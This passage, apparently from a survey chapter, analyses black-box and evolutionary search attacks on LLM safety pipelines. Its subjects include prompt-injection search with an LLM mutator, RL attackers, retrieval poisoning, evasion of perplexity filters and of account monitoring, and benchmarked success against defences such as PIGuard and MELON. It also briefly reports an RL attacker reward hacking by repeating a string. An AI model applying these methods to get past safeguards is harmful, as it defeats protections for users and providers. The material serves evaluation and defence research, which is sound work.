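A population can lose its variety within a few generations, and then it has little advantage over a single candidate. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, proposed a remedy called MAP-Elites. The user chooses a few features of interest and divides their possible values into a grid. For a robot, these might be height and weight, and the algorithm then looks for the fastest robot of each size. It repeats three steps:

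1. Pick an occupied cell at random and make an altered copy of the candidate in it.
2. Measure the copy's features and performance.
3. Place the copy in the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or the copy outperforms the current occupant.

The method keeps a mediocre candidate if it is the best of its kind. This helps because the route to the best solution often passes through worse ones, which an ordinary genetic algorithm would discard. Mouret and Clune report that the method often found better single solutions than searches aimed only at performance, though they called those experiments preliminary.

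Variety also matters because finding ten different weaknesses is more useful to a tester than finding ten versions of the same one. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) applies MAP-Elites to named attack strategies rather than to the wording of prompts. Each cell has a readable label, so developers can sort the failures by type, but the search covers a smaller space.

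The variety of prompts depends on how the search measures similarity. Shelar and Desell divided their population into species, groups of similar prompts that mostly breed among themselves. They compared two measures of similarity, the distance between embeddings and a model's estimate of whether each prompt implies the other. They combined each measure with two ways of forming species and ran every combination ten times, with 2,000 evaluations per run.

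Embeddings mostly grouped prompts by topic. With one of the grouping methods, the implication measure produced a few large species that mixed unrelated topics. These differences had no reliable effect on fitness. In every configuration, the highest-scoring prompts became more alike in meaning as the search went on, even when it preserved more species. An evaluator who wants varied failures should therefore measure the variety of the successful prompts directly.

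### A language model as the mutator

Replacing random words rarely produces a sensible sentence, let alone a better argument. Nasr and colleagues instead had a language model write the planted texts for their prompt-injection attacks on AI agents. Their search has three components.

The controller stores past attempts and, at each step, picks some of the best and some random ones to build on. It uses MAP-Elites with a grid based on length and diversity, and divides the attempts among several separate populations.

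The mutator is a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in these experiments. It receives a description of the goal, the selected attempts, their scores, and the target's response to each, and writes eight new candidates. It can use the responses to identify what went wrong and change the text accordingly, whereas a genetic algorithm that swaps tokens uses only the candidates' relative scores.

The scorer runs each candidate on the target and collects the output. A separate model, the critic, grades the output from 1 to 10.

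The critic matters most when the target returns only text. The simplest score would be whether the attack succeeded, but nearly every early attempt fails, so the search would have no way to tell which failures were closer to success. Nasr and colleagues note that a yes-or-no score essentially reduces the method to random search. Suppose one planted text has no effect on the agent, while another leads it to consider the unwanted action before deciding against it. Both attempts fail, but a critic might grade them 2 and 6, so the controller keeps the second and the mutator builds on it.

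These grades are only a proxy for success, so Nasr and colleagues checked the attacks by hand to make sure none merely exploited a weakness in the scoring. When the target included a detector of planted instructions, the search received the detector's verdict and confidence score as well as the critic's grades, which is more information than most outside attackers would have.

Nasr and colleagues also tried a simpler evolutionary algorithm with a single store of attempts. The MAP-Elites version did better in a few settings, but they doubt the choice of algorithm has a large effect. If they are right, the method's strength comes mostly from the mutator and the feedback it receives.

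### Training the proposer instead

The mutator's weights never change. It improves during a search only because its input contains better examples, and it starts from scratch on the next search. Reinforcement learning changes the weights of the model that proposes the prompts, so what the model learns can carry over to later attempts.

In Nasr and colleagues' version, an attacking model proposes a text, sees the target's output and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. The best of the five scores becomes the session's result. The attack runs 32 independent sessions for each case, then updates the attacking model with GRPO, an algorithm that makes the model more likely to repeat choices from sessions with above-average scores. This update needs gradients only from the attacking model, so the target can remain a black box.

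In training against one defence, the model's early proposals all scored badly. Then a few partly worked, and the model quickly refined those into a reliable attack. Against other defences, the score rose more gradually.

The method is especially prone to reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without achieving the goal. In one test, the attacking model succeeded if it made the target output a particular term, and it could choose both the term and the surrounding text. It learned to repeat a string many times, because language models tend to continue repetitions. This raised its score but gave no information about the defence. Several of these attacks also used the probability that the target assigned to the desired output, so they needed access to more than the target's text output.

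### Asking the target to compare

A critic's grades are its own estimates of the target's behaviour and may be wrong. *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) instead obtained a signal from the target itself, using only its text replies.

They first asked models to rate their confidence from 1 to 100, for example that a picture showed a dog. This failed because the answers were nearly always 0, 5 or 95. A small change to the image almost never changed the rating, so the search couldn't detect gradual progress.

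Asking the model to compare two inputs worked better. The attacker gives it the current input and a slightly altered one, asks which is closer to the goal, and keeps the altered version if the model chooses it. Zhang and colleagues checked the answers on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model whose internal scores they could read. The model wrongly chose the altered image only when the two were nearly equal, so these mistakes did little harm. It more often rejected an altered image that was better, which slows the search but doesn't misdirect it.

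A genetic algorithm could use the same signal, because a tournament between two candidates requires only a decision about which is better.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are easier to attack this way because they compare inputs more accurately. Their results on 57 images support this only in part. The attack's success rate rose from 5.3% on the smallest Qwen model to 47.4% on the largest. Between Llama models with 11 and 90 billion parameters, it rose only from 26.3% to 28.1%, a difference of one image. The attack succeeded more often against Claude Haiku 3.5 (45.6%) than against the more capable Claude Opus 4 (26.3%).

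Comparisons are also of limited use in a pipeline. An attacker can ask the main model which of two prompts it is more likely to follow, but the model has no special information about the filters around it. A filter that returns only "pass" or "block" can't output such a comparison.

### Fluent proposals from diffusion models

Another way to improve a search is to draw its proposals from text that reads naturally. Most language models write from left to right, but a discrete diffusion language model starts with text in which many tokens are missing or scrambled and repairs it over several passes. It can therefore suggest mid-sentence replacements that fit the words on both sides.

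*Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, an ICML 2026 paper, uses a diffusion model to suggest wording for an adversarial suffix and tests each suggestion on the target. Despite the name's similarity to GCG, the suggestions come from patterns the diffusion model learned from ordinary language, not from the target's gradient. The paper describes the setting as "gray-box", between white-box and black-box access. It reports higher success rates than other methods and less frequent detection by filters for improbable text.

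Because the search almost always proposes fluent text, the loss no longer needs a separate term for natural wording, which removes one of the conflicts between objectives. However, the search will probably miss odd strings of tokens that would defeat the system, so a low success rate is evidence only about attacks that read like ordinary text.

### Why retrieval systems attract evolutionary methods

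Many evolutionary attacks target systems that look up documents before answering. An attacker may want a particular document to appear among the $k$ results that reach the main model. Gradient attacks on this step exist, but they need access to the embedding model's weights. Some retrievers instead rank documents with a keyword-matching formula, which has no embeddings to differentiate.

Wang and Yu (2025), in *DeRAG*, attack both kinds by adding a few tokens, usually no more than five, to the user's query. Their loss for a suffix $s$ is

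$$L(s) = \max\left(0,\ \tau_k(s) - \mathrm{sim}(s)\right)$$

where $\mathrm{sim}(s)$ is the target document's similarity to the altered query and $\tau_k(s)$ is the similarity of the document in $k$-th place. Suppose the tenth document scores 0.70 and the target 0.55, so the loss is 0.15. A suffix that raises the target to 0.60 while the tenth document stays at 0.70 lowers the loss to 0.10, even though the ten results are the same as before. The search can therefore measure progress long before it succeeds.

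The search space is also much smaller than for a jailbreak. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about $10^{22}$ possible five-token suffixes, compared with $10^{90}$ for the 20-token suffixes that GCG optimises. Each test also takes little compute, because scoring a candidate doesn't require the main model to write a reply.

Wang and Yu use differential evolution, a method designed for continuous numbers. It creates a new candidate from three existing ones, $s_a$, $s_b$ and $s_c$:

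$$m = s_a + F\,(s_b - s_c)$$

The factor $F$ sets the size of the change. The algorithm then mixes $m$ with a fourth candidate and keeps the result if its loss is no higher than that candidate's.

Applying this formula to text is again difficult because tokens are discrete. If the three candidates have tokens 120, 300 and 200 at some position, and $F$ is 0.5, the new token is 170. Token numbers are largely arbitrary, so token 170 may have nothing in common with the other three, and the mutation is little better than a random draw. Doing the arithmetic on embeddings would be more meaningful, but the result would have to be rounded to the nearest token, as in a continuous relaxation.

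The loss also requires similarity scores, which a developer testing its own system can read but an outside user usually can't. Other methods in the survey by Dong and colleagues evolve passages that an attacker could plant in the document collection, rather than changing the query. One of them, DIGA, scores each passage by its similarity to a group of queries, so one passage can affect many users' searches.

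## What black-box search costs and where it stalls

Black-box search can run on almost any pipeline, but it needs many queries to gather the information that a single gradient provides. For an input with $d$ dimensions, the gradient contains $d$ numbers, while a query returns at most one score. According to Nesterov (2011), in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, computing a full gradient takes no more computation than about four evaluations of the function.

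### The price of doing without gradients

A simple search on a smooth function shows what the missing information costs. At each step it picks a random direction $u$ of length 1, estimates the slope in that direction from two nearby scores, and moves downhill. If the function's curvature is at most $L$ and its gradient is $g$, a well-chosen step along the gradient lowers the function by at least $\lVert g\rVert^2/2L$. A well-chosen step along $u$ lowers it by at least $(g\cdot u)^2/2L$, which on average is

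$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{(g\cdot u)^2}{2L}\right] = \frac{1}{d}\cdot\frac{\lVert g\rVert^2}{2L}$$

Each random step therefore guarantees only $1/d$ as much progress on average, so the search needs about $d$ times as many steps.

Nesterov proved that such methods usually need at most $d$ times as many iterations as gradient methods on convex functions, which have no separate valleys to get stuck in. *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2013) showed that no algorithm can avoid this factor in general. With noisy measurements, reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ iterations with gradients and $d/\varepsilon^2$ with pairs of scores. With single scores it can take at least $d^2/\varepsilon^2$. Pairs need fewer iterations because both scores share the same noise, which largely cancels when the search subtracts one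 from the other. Outside users of a chatbot usually can't control the model's random choices, so they can't get pairs with shared noise.

These results apply only loosely to prompts. They assume small steps on a smooth function, but replacing a token is a large jump. They also compare random directions with an accurate gradient, whereas a token gradient predicts the effect of a replacement poorly. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, random replacement matched GCG on Llama-3 in about twice as many steps. If the results applied directly, black-box search would be 81,920 times slower for a 20-token suffix with 4,096 numbers per embedding.

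Even a smooth function can be much easier to search than its number of dimensions, $d$, suggests. Peng, Tang and Jia (2026), in *Lower Bounds for Smooth Nonconvex Zeroth-Order Optimization*, consider functions whose upward curvature, added up over all directions, is at most $E$ times the maximum curvature in any one direction, $L$. A function of a million variables that curves in only ten directions has an $E$ of about 10. Random search then needs on the order of $ET$ queries instead of $dT$, where $T$ depends on the accuracy required. A search that chooses its test points by a fixed rule can still need about $dT$. The theorem does not establish whether the losses used in prompt attacks have this structure.

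Nesterov also gives practical reasons to do without gradients. Some old software returns only function values, and a programmer's time may cost more than the extra computing. The second reason also applies to pipelines whose gradients need repair.

### A combination lock

The kind of feedback can matter more than the number of dimensions. A combination lock with three dials of ten digits each has 1,000 possible settings.

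| What the lock reveals after each try | Most tries needed |
|---|---|
| Whether it is open | 1,000 |
| Whether the dial being turned is correct | 30 |
| Whether the setting is too high or too low | 10 |

The first lock gives no useful feedback until it opens. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics*, a 2018 survey, gives $(|S|+1)/2$ tries as the lowest possible average for such a search over a set $S$ of settings, which is 500.5 tries for this lock's 1,000 settings. The second lock confirms each dial separately, which splits one problem with 1,000 options into three problems with ten options each. With six dials, the first lock would need up to a million tries and the second up to 60.

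The third lock gives one bit of feedback per failed try, yet it opens within ten tries because each answer rules out half of the remaining settings. An answer of "closed" rules out only one setting. One-bit feedback can therefore be enough for a fast search, as long as both answers are reasonably likely.

This also holds for smooth functions. El Bakkali El Kadi, Bouftini and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy Pairwise-Comparison Random Search for Smooth Nonconvex Optimization*, analyse a search that learns only which of two candidates is better. If the function varies in just $k$ directions and each comparison is correct with probability at least $\tfrac12+p$, the number of comparisons grows as

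$$\frac{k}{p^2\varepsilon^2}$$

The search doesn't require knowing which $k$ directions matter, because moving in the others doesn't affect the comparison. However, errors multiply the bound by 4 when answers are right 75% of the time, and by 100 when they are right 55% of the time. In practice, comparisons tend to become less reliable as the two candidates get closer in quality.

On the first lock, a genetic algorithm can't tell whether one wrong guess is closer than another, as in the hidden-phrase puzzle with only "right" or "wrong" answers. *Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms* (a 2017 overview) describes this type of problem as a huge plateau with one peak. For strings of $n$ bits, no black-box algorithm can find the peak in less than exponential time on average, according to *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021). If the fitness score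 is instead the number of correct bits, many standard evolutionary algorithms need only on the order of $n\log n$ evaluations.

### What a refusal reveals

If a pipeline gives the same refusal whichever module blocked the prompt, an attacker learns little from each failure. Black-box search can still work, because many prompts may defeat the pipeline. If one proposal in 20 succeeds, independent guesses take 20 tries on average, and the search hardly needs feedback. It stalls when successes are rare and all failures look alike.

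When the target returns only a yes-or-no verdict, an attacker can score a prompt by running it repeatedly and measuring how often it succeeds. But reliably telling a 3% success rate from a 1% rate takes roughly 750 runs of each prompt.

The information in a refusal therefore affects security. A message that names the module responsible lets an attacker work on one module at a time, and a confidence score reveals even more. A uniform refusal gives an attacker less information, but it also leaves honest users without an explanation when a filter blocks them by mistake. An unusually quick refusal, whatever its wording, suggests that the input filter made the decision.

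Withholding information slows an attacker down but doesn't remove the weakness. Zhang and colleagues used only text replies, yet their attacks averaged just 5 to 450 queries, depending on the task and model. A developer who tests a pipeline should therefore let the search read every module's score. Otherwise, the search may stall on a weak pipeline and make it look strong.

### Failures without a cause

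Multiple stages also make progress hard to recognise. Suppose an attack has to pass three stages and has a 50% chance at each, so it succeeds 12.5% of the time. A change that raises the chance of passing the first stage to 60% raises overall success to only 15%. Detecting that improvement reliably from final outcomes takes about 3,000 runs of each version, compared with about 400 if the evaluator can observe the first stage directly.

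Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor*, report a search with this problem. They studied self-improving agents, which write reusable instructions for themselves based on past tasks. An attack had to pass through several stages of learning and later use, and a language model revised it according to its final success rate. Across eight settings with GPT-OSS-120B, this outcome-driven search succeeded 28.8% of the time on average, and in three of the settings it never succeeded.

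An attack could fail at different stages, so the overall success rate gave little indication of what to change. Progress at one stage could also undo progress at another. In one setting, a revision raised the share of tests that passed the first stage from 40% to 80%, but none of those tests passed the second. In another setting, overall success fell from 53% to zero in a single round and never recovered.

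Missing information is only part of the explanation. The language model also received records of the agent's behaviour, which contained clues about the failures, but it didn't use them well enough. The search always continued from its latest version, even when an earlier one was better. A genetic algorithm with elitism would have kept the version that succeeded 53% of the time, but it would still have lacked information about which stage to improve.

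### Query counts in practice

Nasr and colleagues measured how many queries their evolutionary search needed to plant instructions that an AI agent would follow. They allowed up to 800 queries per scenario and tested four models from 2024 and 2025, with and without defences. The median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110. The table shows success rates in percent and median queries for two of the models. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, PIGuard is a detector of planted instructions, and MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request to see whether it takes the same actions.

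| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, success | Gemini 2.5 Pro, queries | GPT-5 Mini, success | GPT-5 Mini, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 13 | 75 | 58 |
| Spotlighting | 99 | 14 | 47 | 73.5 |
| PIGuard | 71 | 46 | 49 | 82 |
| MELON | 89 | 20 | 71 | 110 |

A fixed attack template succeeded on none of the GPT-5 Mini tests, so searching made a large difference. But the median query counts exclude every scenario in which the search failed, so they understate how many queries the search takes overall. With PIGuard on GPT-5 Mini, successful searches took a median of 82 queries, but more than half of all searches found no working attack within 800. If every failed search had used all 800 queries, the failures alone would have added more than 800 queries per success.

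The searches with the lowest median query counts involve very little evolution. The mutator writes eight candidates at a time, so a success at query 13 comes in the second batch. On such easy targets, the method relies mostly on the mutator's existing knowledge of persuasive text. GPT-5 Mini usually took between 8 and 14 batches, which gave feedback more chances to influence the candidates.

Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. Nasr and colleagues also found high variance between runs and expected several independent runs to do better than one long one. Four runs of 200 queries use the same budget as one run of 800. If each of the four has an independent 50% chance of success, at least one will succeed 94% of the time. But if the attack always succeeds in half of the scenarios and never in the other half, extra runs will not raise the success rate above 50%.

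Some evidence suggests that the search missed attacks that would have worked. On 29 scenarios that Nasr and colleagues also gave to human participants, the search succeeded in 20 (69%), while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. The comparison favours the humans, because up to several hundred people attempted each scenario while the search had a single run. Even so, a stalled search is weak evidence of safety.

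Counting queries to the target also leaves out much of the cost. Nasr and colleagues ran their mutator with its maximum reasoning budget, and a critic graded every result. Such a mutator, like a surrogate, is worth its cost only if enough of its proposals work. Parallel runs finish sooner but cost the same or more in total.

### Higher scores without success

A longer search is also more likely to select a candidate because of an error in its score. Suppose 800 candidates all deserve a grade of 4, and a critic's grades have random errors with a standard deviation of one point. The highest grade will be around 7, even though the candidates are equally good. Regrading the top candidate on a fresh reply would usually give a grade of about 4.

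Regrading doesn't remove a systematic error, like the one that rewarded Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attacker for repeating a string. The remedy is to measure success with a separate check, such as whether the agent carried out the planted action, and to read a sample of the results.

### Convergence and starting points

Plateaus in a run can come from the population as well as the feedback. With two-candidate tournaments and no mutation or crossover, the share $q$ of the population that consists of copies of the best candidate becomes, on average,

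$$q' = 1-(1-q)^2$$

In a population of 64, one candidate's copies grow to about 12% after three generations, 64% after six and 98% after eight. Mutation slows this, but if its changes are small, the population still ends up as variations on one idea. This premature convergence may be why AutoDAN stalled at 19.5% on Llama-3, although a poor loss or poor starting prompts could also explain it.

MAP-Elites and separate populations preserve variety, but doing so also uses up queries. If a search divides 800 queries evenly among 100 cells of a grid, each cell gets eight, which is one batch from the mutator. Restarts are simpler and need no definition of variety, but each run has to repeat work done in earlier ones.

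Restarting from the same prompts may also lead back to the same dead end. Good starting points had a large effect on random search against Llama-2, and they also matter for images. Against Claude Opus 4, Zhang and colleagues fooled the model on 26.3% of images by search alone and 31.6% by transferring images from surrogates. Starting the search from the transferred images raised the success rate to 64.9%. On the smallest Qwen model, however, adding search did not improve on the 66.6% achieved by transfer alone.

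Starting prompts can also limit what a search discovers. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among their automated attacks, even though the mutator tried many formats and disguises. An evaluator can start separate runs from different kinds of prompt, including ordinary text. The evaluator should also report the starting prompts, since a comparison between two algorithms is unreliable if one started from better prompts.

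Some searches instead restrict the space of prompts to make it manageable. In *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service*, Manu, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked for prompts that make a model write far too much. Their evolutionary search started around a short seed and considered only prompts of three to seven word-like tokens. On Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, 25.2% of trials produced output at least twice as long as the model's context window, the amount of text it can normally handle. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning achieved 64.3%, but it could write prompts of up to about 64 tokens. Its larger search space and its training may explain the difference as much as any weakness of evolutionary search.

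### Many similar queries

A provider can also detect a black-box search by comparing each request with earlier ones from the same account, because the search sends hundreds of related prompts, most of which fail. Suppose a provider recognises every attempt and suspends accounts after 50 suspicious requests. With the query counts that Nasr and colleagues measured, at least half of the successful searches against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro would finish before the suspension, compared with fewer than half of those against GPT-5 Mini with MELON.

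Detection is less certain in practice. A filter that compares wording will miss prompts that a language model has thoroughly rewritten, while one that compares topics may flag a legitimate user who is rephrasing a question. More varied candidates make the series of queries harder to recognise but can slow the search. Parallel runs produce more traffic at once. An attack optimised on a surrogate model avoids most of this exposure, since the provider sees only the finished prompts.

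Developers can switch off such monitoring when they test their own systems, which helps them find weaknesses in the model and filters. But the success rate they measure this way applies to an attacker whom nobody interrupts. To estimate the risk from outside users, they need to test again with monitoring on and count every query, including those from failed runs and restarts.

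## Gradient attacks and black-box search compared in experiments

A fair comparison would give both kinds of attack the same target, judge, computing budget and starting prompts, and vary only how they choose the next candidate. Wang and colleagues came close to this by replacing GCG's gradient shortlist with random tokens. The original GCG did better on both Llama models with the same number of steps. Most other experiments compare complete attacks, which also differ in their templates, losses and feedback, so a gap between two success rates may have little to do with gradients.

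### Twelve defences, one gradient attack

Nasr and colleagues, who recommend searching in text rather than using gradients, tested twelve recent defences. For each defence, they chose the attacks they thought most likely to work from a set that included GCG, reinforcement learning and an evolutionary search in which a language model mutates the candidate attacks. The table gives the success rates of the automated attacks in percent. In the last seven rows, the defended model was Gemini 2.5 Pro.

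| Defence | How it works | Attack | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Adds an optimised instruction to the prompt | GCG | 96 |
| RPO | Adds an optimised instruction to the prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98 |
| Circuit breakers | Retrains the model | Reinforcement learning | 100 |
| StruQ | Retrains the model | Reinforcement learning | 100 |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key | Reinforcement learning | over 80 (accuracy on the attacker's task) |
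| MetaSecAlign | Retrains the model | Evolutionary search | 96 |
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | Evolutionary search | 99 |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Evolutionary search | 95 |
| Protect AI | Detects planted instructions | Evolutionary search | 90 |
| PromptGuard | Detects planted instructions | Evolutionary search | 94 |
| Model Armor | Detects planted instructions | Evolutionary search | 90 |
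| PIGuard | Detects planted instructions | Evolutionary search | 71 |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time without the request | Evolutionary search | 89 |

GCG was tested only against RPO, where it did almost as well as reinforcement learning. The two-point gap is too small to rank the methods, and the attacks also used different information. GCG used only the model's loss, while the score for reinforcement learning also included a harmfulness classifier's output. RPO is also an easy case for gradient attacks, because it only adds text to the prompt and doesn't add another module.

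The recommendation is therefore based more on the researchers' experience than on a direct comparison. They couldn't have computed gradients for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Model Armor, which are proprietary, but they could have compared the two methods on MetaSecAlign and the other three detectors, which are open.

The attacker's knowledge of the defence also made a large difference. When MELON protected Llama-3.3 70B, the same evolutionary search succeeded 76% of the time if the attacker didn't know about the defence, and 95% if the attacker knew exactly how MELON worked.

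Human testers, who also search in text, beat the search algorithm as a group, by 100% to 69% on the 29 scenarios that both attempted. But of the three people who attempted every scenario, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the algorithm. The comparison did not include GCG, so it supports including human testers but provides no evidence about gradients.

### Equal limits on fluency and computing

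In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) compared five attacks on ten open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. They gave every model the same protective system prompt and an input filter for improbable text, and measured how much computation each attack used.

The filter relies on how often pairs of neighbouring tokens occur in a collection of about a trillion tokens. For every window of eight tokens, $w_1$ to $w_8$, it computes the perplexity

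$$\left(\prod_{n=2}^{8}\frac{1}{P(w_n\mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7}$$

where $P(w_n\mid w_{n-1})$ is the estimated probability that $w_n$ follows $w_{n-1}$. A prompt passes only if every window stays below 38,276, a limit that admits 99.9% of ordinary text. Because the formula averages over seven pairs, common pairs can compensate for a rare one. If six pairs each have a probability of 1 in 1,000, the seventh can be as unlikely as 1 in 100 trillion. An attacker can therefore use some very odd combinations of tokens, as long as they are spread out.

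The filter stops nearly all prompts from the ordinary versions of GCG and random search. Boreiko and colleagues therefore adapted every attack to it. Their GCG, for example, considers only replacements that pass the filter. The table gives average success rates in percent.

| Attack | How it finds prompts | No filter | Filter, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | Random token changes inside a manually written template | 89 | 82 |
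| GCG | Gradient shortlist, no template | 28 | 24 |
| AutoDAN | Genetic algorithm on readable prompts | 22 | 19 |
| PAIR | A language model rewrites the request | 13 | 13 |
| BEAST | Beam search for a suffix | 10 | 10 |

Adapting GCG reduced the filter's effect to four percentage points. Easily detecting GCG's usual gibberish is therefore weak evidence that a filter stops gradient attacks, at least when its limit is this permissive.

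The results don't show that either gradient attacks or black-box search is better overall, since the best and the worst attack both work without gradients. GCG, the gradient attack, and AutoDAN, the genetic algorithm, had similar average success rates but differed widely on individual models. Without the filter, GCG succeeded on 36% of requests to Llama-2 7B and AutoDAN on 1%. On Gemma-2 2B, AutoDAN succeeded on 61% and GCG on 32%.

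Random search had the largest lead, but it used a template that GCG lacked. The template can't fully explain the lead, because it never worked on Llama-2 by itself in the original tests by Andriushchenko and colleagues. Still, GCG might have done just as well with the same template, which the experiment didn't test. PAIR's low score is also poor evidence about current attacks that use a language model to write prompts, because it used Mixtral 8x7B, a far weaker model than the Gemini 2.5 Pro that Nasr and colleagues used.

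Nor were the budgets exactly equal in practice. Each attack kept its own rule for stopping early, so some used less computing than others.

### The same methods without their templates

*Claudini* ranked GCG and random search in the opposite order. It compared 33 attacks, four of them gradient-free, on random target tokens. It removed templates, specially chosen starting suffixes and judges from all the methods, so that only the optimisers differed. The table gives the mean loss on five models, where lower is better.

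| Method | Mean loss |
|---|---|
| GCG | 4.43 |
| Genetic algorithm (Lapid and colleagues) | 10.51 |
| Random search (Andriushchenko and colleagues) | 12.33 |
| Random search (Nurlanov and colleagues) | 13.01 |
| Best-of-N, repeated random changes | 15.73 |

GCG beat all four gradient-free methods on every model. The comparison was fair to the gradient-free methods because the compute budget counted the backward pass for gradient methods and only forward passes for gradient-free ones. But using gradients didn't guarantee a good result, since the worst of all 33 methods, with a loss of 17.77, also used them.

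Random search thus fell from far ahead of GCG to far behind it when the researchers removed its template and starting suffix. The goal also changed, from harmful replies to random tokens, so the removal may not explain the whole reversal. *Claudini* also warns that a method can rank low in this comparison because it relied on the removed parts. Still, the result suggests that random search owes much of its success on chat models to its template and starting suffix, not to any weakness of gradients.

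### A stack of seven safeguards

In *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble*, Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues (2026) tested seven safeguards, separately and together, on Vicuna 7B, an open model from 2023, using 100 harmful requests. Their main attack was a genetic algorithm that recombines readable sentences and, like AutoDAN, scores the resulting prompts by the affirmative-prefix loss. It ranks prompts that pass the filters above blocked ones, but keeps some blocked prompts for further recombination.

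The likelihood filter blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability, and the token-anomaly filter checks for unusual tokens. Two probes, both small classifiers, take the target's internal activations as input. A priming prompt encourages the target to refuse. A voting defence, as in *SmoothLLM*, runs the target on altered copies of the prompt and takes the majority outcome. The 8-billion-parameter guard model classifies both prompts and replies.

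The table gives success rates in percent over three runs. In the rewriting attack, a language model reads the target's reply and then revises its own prompt.

| Safeguard | Genetic search | Rewriting attack | One fixed suffix | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 22 | 32 | 7 |
| Likelihood filter | 72 | 24 | 0 | 7 |
| Token-anomaly filter | 74 | 24 | 32 | 7 |
| Probe, early layer | 75 | 21 | 32 | 3 |
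| Probe, middle layer | 73 | 21 | 29 | 3 |
| Priming prompt | 75 | 7 | 13 | 3 |
| Voting defence | 65 | 19 | 5 | 3 |
| Guard model | 3 | 19 | 0 | 0 |

The likelihood filter blocked all 100 prompts that carried the suffix and none of the 100 that the genetic search produced. This shows how much a filter's measured strength depends on the attack, but it doesn't compare genetic search with a gradient attack, because the evaluators appended the same suffix to every request instead of optimising a new one against each safeguard.

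#### GCG in the earlier version

An earlier version of the study ran GCG separately against each safeguard on Vicuna. GCG never got past the likelihood filter, while the genetic search succeeded on 66% of requests. Against the voting defence, GCG succeeded on 2% and the genetic search on 54%. GCG did slightly better than the genetic search against the token-anomaly filter, at 42% to 35%. The revised version reports no success rate for a gradient search of its own.

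These results favour fluent search against defences that detect or disrupt unusual strings. They seem to conflict with the small loss that Boreiko and colleagues measured after adapting GCG, but the filter in that study blocked only about 0.1% of ordinary prompts, rather than 1%. The GCG search was also small, with at most 3,840 exact evaluations per request, or 1.5% of GCG's original budget, although the genetic search used only 720.

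Without any safeguard, the two methods had similar success rates on Llama-2 7B. GCG succeeded on 37% of 100 requests and the genetic search on 40% of 50. Both used the same kind of loss and the same judge, so the comparison is better matched than most, although only the genetic search started from readable sentences. The similarity may not hold, because the revised study reports only 15% for the genetic search on this model.

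#### Two attacks, two verdicts on the guard

Only the guard model seemed worthwhile against the genetic search, cutting its success rate from 74% to 3%. The rewriting attack succeeded 19% of the time against the same guard, with a median of 24 evaluations per request instead of 720. It did worse than the genetic search against every other safeguard, as expected with a smaller budget, so budget can't explain its advantage against the guard. Alotaibi and colleagues attribute that advantage to wording, because the guard recognises the genetic search's framing sentences as signs of an attack, while the rewriting attack changes the request itself until it looks harmless.

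Neither attack used gradients, but they produced very different results against the same safeguard. An evaluator who relies on a single black-box method can be misled as badly as one who relies on GCG.

#### Predicting the strength of the stack

Alotaibi and colleagues predicted how well six safeguards would work together without the guard by counting the requests on which separate attacks had defeated all six. They predicted that an attack would succeed on 47% of requests, but a direct attack on the combined safeguards succeeded on 57%.

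They attribute the difference to interactions between the safeguards, but randomness in the search could produce much of it. Suppose an evaluator attacks the undefended model twice and counts only the requests on which both runs succeed. Each run succeeds on a share $p = 0.74$ of requests, and the correlation between runs is $\phi = 0.62$, so the expected share is

$$p^2 + \phi\,p(1-p) \approx 0.67$$

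If the evaluator treated these runs as tests of two different safeguards, the calculation would predict that combining them lowers success from 74% to 67%, even though there is no safeguard. Alotaibi and colleagues also measured gaps of about 7 to 9 points for pairs of safeguards, so whatever the cause, separate tests made the pairs look stronger than they were. One of those pairs consisted of two filters that blocked almost none of the genetic search's prompts.

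The earlier version of the study had the opposite result. A direct attack on a stack of six safeguards succeeded on none of the 100 requests, although separate tests predicted 19%. Alotaibi and colleagues noted at the time that this meant only that the search had found no prompt that passed all six. The revised version uses different filter thresholds, at which the token-anomaly filter is almost inactive, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

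In tests on Llama-2 7B, a search also missed working prompts, which made the undefended model look much safer than it was. The genetic search succeeded on 15% of requests against the undefended model and 50% against the voting defence. Most of the increase came from better prompts, because the undefended model also gave harmful replies to 42% of the prompts written for the voting defence. The search against the voting defence averaged its loss over altered copies of each prompt. It also had more time, because it started from the best prompts found by the search on the undefended model.

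The full stack of seven safeguards let through 2% of attacks on Vicuna, statistically indistinguishable from the 3% that got past the guard alone. But the full stack refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with 26% for the guard alone.

All of these figures depend on an automated judge whose labels often differed from people's. One of the researchers labelled 618 replies, mostly ones where the judge had been inconsistent or declined to answer, and found more successes than the judge had. The gap between 74% and 3% is too large for this to matter much, but differences of a few points between the other safeguards are unreliable.

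### Attacks that use the structure of the system

An attack designed for a single model can fail against even a weak pipeline. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) reports that an ordinary black-box attack had a 0% success rate against an open-source safeguard pipeline, while a staged black-box attack had a 71% success rate.

In *When Efficiency Backfires*, Sun, Chen and Li (2026) attacked model cascades, which save computing by sending each query to a small model first. A decision module, usually another small language model, then checks whether the answer is good enough, and if it isn't, a larger model takes over. The attacker may want wrong answers, higher costs or harmful replies.

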